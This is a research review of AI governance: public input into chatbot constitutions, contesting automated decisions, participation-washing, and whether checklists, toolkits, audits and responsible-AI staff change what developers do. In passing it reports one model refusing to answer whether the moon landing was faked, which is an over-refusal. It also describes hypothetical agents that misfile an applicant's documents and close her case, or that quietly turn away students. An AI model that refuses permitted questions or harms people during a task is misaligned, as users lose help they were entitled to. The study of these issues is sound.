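The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients had no experience of how the service worked, and that 412 Food Rescue did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. The project therefore gave the people who run, supply and use the service real power over what to optimise, but not the people who depend on it most.

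### Can the public write rules for a chatbot?

A food charity can list the groups it affects, but a chatbot may have users in every country. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to give a whole population a say. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used a training method in which a model evaluates possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had already written its own constitution, and the researchers asked 1,002 American adults for another.

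The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

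Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To measure a statement's support, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. A statement with 90% support in group A and 85% in group B scores 0.77. A statement with 100% support in group A and 65% in group B scores 0.65. Both have 88% support overall, but only the first would pass the cut-off of about 0.72. The researchers set this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

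They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public's placed more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. Human raters found it slightly less harmless, but the gap was barely significant, equivalent to the other model winning about 53% of comparisons.

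The model built with public input gave answers to opinion-survey questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's, probably because it more often declined to take sides. Americans may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model built with public input explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

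Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested this for individual principles. Critics also question the voting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support partly answers this, but it protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. People with an unusual disability would be counted within one of the two. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and compares choosing a constitution to electing several winners at once. Some voting rules for such elections guarantee every sufficiently large group some of its choices, which selecting the 95 most widely accepted ideas does not do.

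### Later experiments

In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions. A model applying the Model Spec matched their rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposals, and the company decided which to adopt. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

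OpenAI had reasons to keep the final decision. Someone who ranks four answers to one question may not consider whether the same permissive rule would enable mass political manipulation. But a company could explain that risk to participants and ask them again. Although OpenAI accepted some of the changes, it kept the final decision, so the exercise was consultation.

The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus wrote a charter of 11 principles, then asked 163 Swiss residents whether they agreed with it (*Apertus*, 2025). The developers planned to open the charter to wider revision later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the main AI companies have explored democratic control of alignment but do not seem to have adopted it in any meaningful way.

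*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement for national models, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions of a model's constitution, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. If groups still disagreed after an informed discussion, the constitution would mark the provision as contested and print the minority's version alongside the majority's, so that a group that lost every time could point to the record.

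They tested the scheme only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half the seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were acting in bad faith. With three-quarters of the seats, developers could keep the constitution safe however many citizens were malicious. This result depends on no developer acting in bad faith, but bad faith by developers is one of the dangers that public control is supposed to guard against. Even with no malicious citizens, the committee was overwhelmed, with an average of 465 items still waiting for review at the end.

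All these projects assumed that someone would build the model. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes involving the public earlier, through a citizens' assembly that is independent of AI companies and governments and sets the pace of development. Unless the assembly could make companies obey it, its decisions would be only advice.

### Contesting what a system has done

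Few of the people a system affects help design it, so most depend on being able to challenge it afterwards. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) calls this contestability and notes that most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly include it. Kars Alfrink and colleagues want designers to provide for it from the start. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), they define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, with a procedure that connects the people subject to decisions with the people who control the system. Their framework combines five system features with six development practices, but it has not been validated and gives practitioners little guidance on applying it.

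*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) lists internal review, a complaints office, a tribunal or court, and a button in the system itself as routes for complaints and appeals. Each route has to be easy to find and use. People may need a justification as well as an explanation. "Your income was above the limit" explains a refusal, but a pensioner whose son gave her money for a new boiler may want to know why the office counts a gift as income.

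Alfrink and colleagues assume in their definition that there is a decision and a person subject to it. Their definition suits a refused loan better than a generated letter, which can contain dozens of statements that nobody consciously decided on. The pensioner can show the office the wrong deadline in her letter, and should not have to prove how the chatbot arrived at it. Correcting the letter now would not help her, so the office would have to accept her late appeal.

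An AI agent's action may leave an applicant with no evidence of a decision to contest. Suppose the agent files her payslip under another applicant's name, finds her application incomplete and closes it. None of these steps looks like a refusal, and she may wait for weeks before she asks what happened. The office could make such actions contestable by treating any action that changes an applicant's position as a decision, telling her what happened and naming a person who can reverse it. It would also have to save the instructions, the files the agent read and each step it took, because running the agent again might produce a different result. Reversing the action includes undoing its effects elsewhere. For example, if the agent has told the housing department that she has no claim, the office would have to correct that too.

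Some harms appear only across many cases. The research-group leader's agent was mostly turning away students, but no student could have shown this from their own refusal. Someone with access to all the records, such as an ombudsman or a students' representative, would need the right to bring that complaint.

### Does participation lend legitimacy without power?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look fair while keeping control of it. There is a precedent in city planning, where experts may hold the public workshops a city requires before granting a permit, but ignore what people say.

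Sloane and colleagues pointed out that millions of people already participate in AI through unpaid work. People who pick out traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling training data, often without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues called for consent, a way to opt out and payment for such work. They wanted each consultation designed for its setting, and they reserved the word "justice" for long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. Such partnerships are expensive to repeat in every place, while AI companies make money by selling the same product everywhere.

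Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees replied that a little participation is better than none. This is true if two hours with pensioners reveal that they cannot read the letters. Meg Young similarly argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that affected people can direct developers towards real problems. But Delgado and colleagues answer that token participation can be worse than none if it exploits people's time, strengthens those who already have power or takes the place of something better. If the city could use a two-hour workshop as a reason to reject demands for a veto, pensioners might be better off without the workshop.

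Beltoft and colleagues defend consultation as long as the organisers are honest about how much power it gives participants. In their own scheme, they class citizens' suggestions as "tokenism", a term from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, and leave binding decisions to the committee. They admit that they can urge developers to take the public seriously but cannot stop them from ignoring it. An organisation could go further by promising in advance to publish every proposal it rejects, with its reasons. Participants would still have no vote, but it would be harder to claim their support for a decision they had opposed.

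*Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026), a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, argues that marginalised communities usually have little power to address a technology's harms until after they occur. It proposes proactive accountability, which would give communities power earlier. For the benefit office, this could mean that the city needs the consent of a panel of claimants to renew the software contract.

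Even when affected people have real power, it needs limits. A panel of current claimants might vote for rules that keep out new ones, and a majority might support rules that discriminate against migrants. Lee and colleagues suggest restricting democratic control of algorithms to choices that are compatible with principles everyone can accept. If the city alone decides what those principles are, it can use them to overrule any vote it dislikes, so a court or another independent body would be a safer judge.

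## Do checklists, toolkits and audits change what developers do?

A panel of pensioners can judge only the software that a firm offers the city. Whether the firm checked its letter-writing chatbot for wrong deadlines before selling it depends on the firm's own staff and procedures. Researchers, governments and companies have produced many tools to make such checks routine. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, 2025) reviewed more than 220 of them and concluded that it was still unclear who in an organisation should do which task, and when.

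In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that developers publish with a trained model to describe its intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and its known limits. The developers of the model behind the benefit letters could use a card to warn that nobody had tested the model on appeal deadlines.

In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers a product from the first idea until after launch. At each stage the team looks for possible harms, and if it cannot fix one, it writes down why. Madaio and colleagues meant the items to start discussions, because a team can tick a box without discussing anything.

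An impact assessment is a questionnaire about a planned system's likely effects. Microsoft asks its product teams to use one to list who could benefit or suffer, starting at the earliest design stage. Canadian federal departments must complete one before they automate administrative decisions. Their answers determine an impact level from one to four, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision.

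*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit in which employees who did not build a product examine it before release. The auditors compare its intended use with the company's principles, work out whom it affects, collect documents such as model cards, and test the system for failures. They then rank the risks and plan how to address them. The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary consultancy that is building a child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth that detects smiles. Because the example is invented, it cannot show that real companies would act on an audit.

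| Instrument | Who completes it | What it records | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The team that built the model | Intended uses, test results, limits | Anyone who considers using the model |
| Fairness checklist | The product team | Possible harms, and reasons for leaving any unfixed | The product team |
| Canadian impact assessment | The department planning to use the system | Answers that produce an impact level | The department, but the level can require a person to make each final decision |
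| Internal audit | Employees outside the product team | Test results, ranked risks, a plan for fixing them | The company's managers |

Of these four, only the Canadian assessment changes who may make the system's decisions. Under the checklist and the audit, the company that wants to sell a product still decides whether to release it.

### Two questions about oversight

The *Responsible AI Question Bank* takes questions from five such frameworks, including the Canadian and Microsoft assessments, and adds others based on the EU's AI Act and an international management standard. It has 245 questions at three levels of detail, for executives, managers and technical staff. Nine questions concern human oversight.

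One question for managers is whether they "define, assess, and document processes for human oversight" in line with the organisation's policies. Another, adapted for agents, is "Does the agent record all the recommendations or decisions made by the system?" The benefit office could truthfully answer yes to both while its caseworker signs 30 letters an hour, and the documented process might include that quota.

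The question bank's developers, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, recognised that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking and recommended also asking for evidence. That helps only if the evidence concerns what people do. They suggest measuring the percentage of AI roles and responsibilities that a company has defined, but the benefit office could score 100% on this measure without finding out whether its caseworker ever catches a mistake.

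They also suggest scoring compliance with the AI Act using 21 equally weighted questions. A company that had done everything except provide for human oversight would score 20 out of 21, the same as one that had only forgotten to register its system. Readers would see the serious failing in the individual answers but not in the total.

In 2023 the question list's developers tried an early version on eight scientific projects at an Australian research organisation, interviewing each team for an hour and a half and returning a few months later. The questions turned up risks. For example, the head of a drug-discovery project had not considered who would own chemical formulas stored in a partner university's files. The most common serious weakness was accountability, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. Participants found the list too long and some questions premature,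 so the list's developers assigned each question to a stage of development. They did not report whether any project changed its software as a result.

### How practitioners misread the tools

Toolkits are software packages that calculate, for example, how a model's errors differ between men and women. Constantinides and colleagues highlighted several studies of such toolkits in their proposal for the 2024 special interest group. These studies mostly concern models that produce scores or labels.

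In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two tools that show how a model's inputs affect its predictions, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts meant. Many trusted the tools too much, and some invented reasons for suspicious results. In one chart, the predictions jumped at age 38 because the researchers had filled in missing ages with the average. A user who trusts the chart may mistake this jump for a real change in people's careers at that age.

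In 2022, Wesley Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to think aloud as they worked with fairness toolkits. Some tried to remove bias by deleting the column recording people's sex. This often fails, because a model can infer much of the same information from other columns, such as part-time work or career breaks. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check whether the model treats women worse. The toolkits gave users little help in explaining fairness problems to colleagues without technical training.

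In 2023 Agathe Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners. The less experienced ones tended to stay within the measures and methods in their toolkit. Some calculated all the available measures without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Practitioners with more experience and a broader education were more likely to look for problems that the toolkit could not measure.

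In the same year, Qiaosi Wang and colleagues studied designers of AI products by interviewing user-experience staff and responsible-AI specialists at a large technology company. The designers were adapting their usual methods. They tried to get their teams to think about harms early, built prototypes with those harms in mind, and evaluated products at several stages. They also turned users' experiences with language models into advice for engineers. They had no toolkit to do this work for them and wanted more support with it.

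Toolkits have since become more familiar. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Many participants in the early studies had never heard of fairness toolkits, but in studies from 2023 onwards, many were using them at work and adapting them to their products. Some companies had begun to judge employees' performance partly on the quality of their documentation. Practitioners still misread results, however, and studies published as late as 2025 found them trusting results they did not understand.

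### Teams that work with generative AI

A fairness toolkit can compare how often a scoring system wrongly refuses men and women, but it is much less clear what to compare when a chatbot writes a different letter for each applicant. Deng and colleagues found that generative AI had widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge, partly because its outputs are so varied and the groups it affects are hard to identify. Teams that build on another company's model also know little about how it was trained.

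Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who coordinate the engineers and designers working on a product and prepare it for release. They interviewed 25 in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Everyone used generative AI at work, but some used it only as an assistant, without building it into products.

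| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Documented data or models, or taken similar steps towards transparency | 30.7% |
| Tested for bias | 30.0% |
| Audited a generative AI tool | 25.4% |
| Attacked a system to find its weaknesses ("red teaming") | 14.2% |
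| None of the practices listed | 19.8% |

One person can help protect privacy without asking anyone, for example by keeping customers' names out of a prompt. Audits and red teaming take money, specialists and time, and fewer people had done them. When asked what made responsible use difficult, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like in practice.

All eight practices in the survey were more common where people reported committed leaders, written principles or a policy on generative AI. The largest difference was for red teaming, the odds of which were about 14 times as high with a policy. A 14-fold difference in odds is smaller when expressed as a share of people. For example, if 5% did red teaming without a policy, about 43% would do it with one, which is roughly nine times as many. The estimate is imprecise because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done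 any red teaming. The survey cannot show that policies cause testing, since a company that already tests its products may be more likely to write a policy.

### Writing oversight into a system's requirements

Companies often arrange oversight after they have designed the software, when it may be too late to change what a reviewer can see. Mao and colleagues would include oversight in the requirements, the list developers work from of what a system must do. Their four-step method from 2025 looks for duties that nobody has been assigned, and they explain it using an assistant that suggests changes to legal contracts.

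| Step | What analysts ask | The contract assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | How often can people intervene, and how much of its reasoning can they see? | They can rarely intervene and see little of its reasoning |
| 2. Describe the people | What authority does each person have, and what does each one do? | A paralegal approves each change, and a senior lawyer monitors the process |
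| 3. Look for gaps | Who is responsible for something without the means to control or understand it? | The paralegal approves changes that she cannot trace to evidence, and the lawyer cannot see how the assistant reached them |
| 4. Write requirements | What must the software and the people do to close each gap? | The assistant shows sources, reasons and its confidence, and keeps logs. The paralegal checks the evidence, and the lawyer audits the logs |

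Twenty-four people, 17 of them students, tried the method. Each wrote requirements for two imaginary hospital systems, one that helps doctors plan treatment and one that sends patients summaries after they go home. For one system they used a standard method, and for the other they added the new steps. Two experts rated the documents out of five without knowing which method had produced each one.

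The new documents scored higher for consistency (4.46, compared with 3.67) and, by the same margin, for showing how each requirement followed from a gap. They scored only slightly higher for completeness (3.67, compared with 3.63). This suggests that the method helped people organise their concerns about oversight more than find new ones. The method added only about a minute and a half to a half-hour task.

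Every participant used the standard method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants preferred the new method, but the questionnaire asked them to agree or disagree that it was better, which may have encouraged them to agree. Nobody built either hospital system, so the test could not show whether better documents lead to better oversight.

The contract example shows why they might not. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations undid most of the benefit of sources, so an assistant that shows both could leave the paralegal worse at spotting errors than one that shows only sources. She must also check the evidence for every change, but the requirements don't set aside time for this. Before settling on the requirements, a developer could plant errors in contracts and test whether paralegals using a prototype catch them.

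### Can responsible-AI staff stop a release?

Larger companies increasingly employ responsible AI specialists, and some have oversight boards with members from several departments. Interview studies suggest that these specialists usually have to bargain with the teams whose work they examine. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), AI ethics staff described limiting their work to the most urgent problems and negotiating with product teams over which ones to fix before launch. Some product teams made ethical decisions without consulting them. One participant said that product teams had not given the ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so even careful tests might have missed faults in the real product.

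Warnings can also come too late. A researcher interviewed for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) had helped develop models that write image descriptions, which blind people rely on. By the time the researcher published a paper on the models' limitations, a product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly target.

The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly did not see themselves as the people who could hold up a release, although engineers and ethics specialists in earlier studies had seen them that way. They thought their job was to uphold standards set by senior managers, and some assumed that another team had already checked for harm. Widder and Nafus found the same diffusion of responsibility among engineers, one level lower in the organisation.

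Promotion was part of the problem. One product manager explained that rewards in the industry are "very tied to shipping stuff", so a person who agrees to a delay may miss out on them. Smith and colleagues concluded that delaying a product takes support from the wider organisation. They did not ask in their survey how often anyone had delayed or stopped one, which would be a better measure of authority than the number of people with "responsible AI" in their job titles.

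More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Several found that leaders resisted it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had the most difficulty because they were often struggling to survive and had no specialist team. Most of this evidence comes from people who want more resources for responsible AI, and their managers might describe the same disputes differently. But five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so some of the criticism comes from inside the industry.

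Practitioners had more success when they could point to a law or a customer who wanted the work done. Companies can also make a check part of the release process. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study described a tool in which staff request data and record its source and licence. Once someone approves the request, its number goes into the product's record, where security or compliance staff can find it. The software firm could similarly require each new version of its chatbot to pass a deadline test before release. An engineer would then not have to persuade a manager each time, although senior managers could still drop the rule.

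### From a popular tool to a safer product

Much of the research on these tools is about whether people find them useful. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that only four publications in its collection of more than 30 directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Two of the four reported on workshop guides, one used in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Ease of use can conflict with effectiveness, because a tool may have to slow people down to make them notice a problem, as Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs did.

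A toolkit's popularity is also weak evidence that it changes what developers do. CSIRO adapted 42 of its questions for investors who want to assess companies' use of AI, and more than 1,000 people downloaded the report in the first week, but someone who downloads it may never put any of the questions to a company.

A few studies have measured how well people notice possible harms. Farsight, which Zijie Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows developers possible harms and news reports of past AI failures while they write instructions for a language model. In a study of 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This result is more convincing than a satisfaction score, but a developer who has thought of a harm may still lack the time or permission to prevent it.

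Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which only two were controlled experiments and 106 used interviews. Interviews are a poor way to learn whether a checklist reduced harm, since teams that adopt a checklist may already have been more careful. Deng and colleagues also excluded studies that evaluated tools without involving practitioners, so they may have missed some technical evidence.

The clearest evidence that an audit changed products comes from one done by outside researchers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions.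 Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

The comparison with Amazon suggests that industry-wide progress does not fully explain the improvement. The audit named the companies, used a public set of photographs and measured something with a right answer, so anyone could check whether the companies had fixed the problem. An internal audit can examine a product before it harms anyone, which outsiders can rarely do. But if the company keeps the results to itself, nobody outside can tell whether it acted on them.
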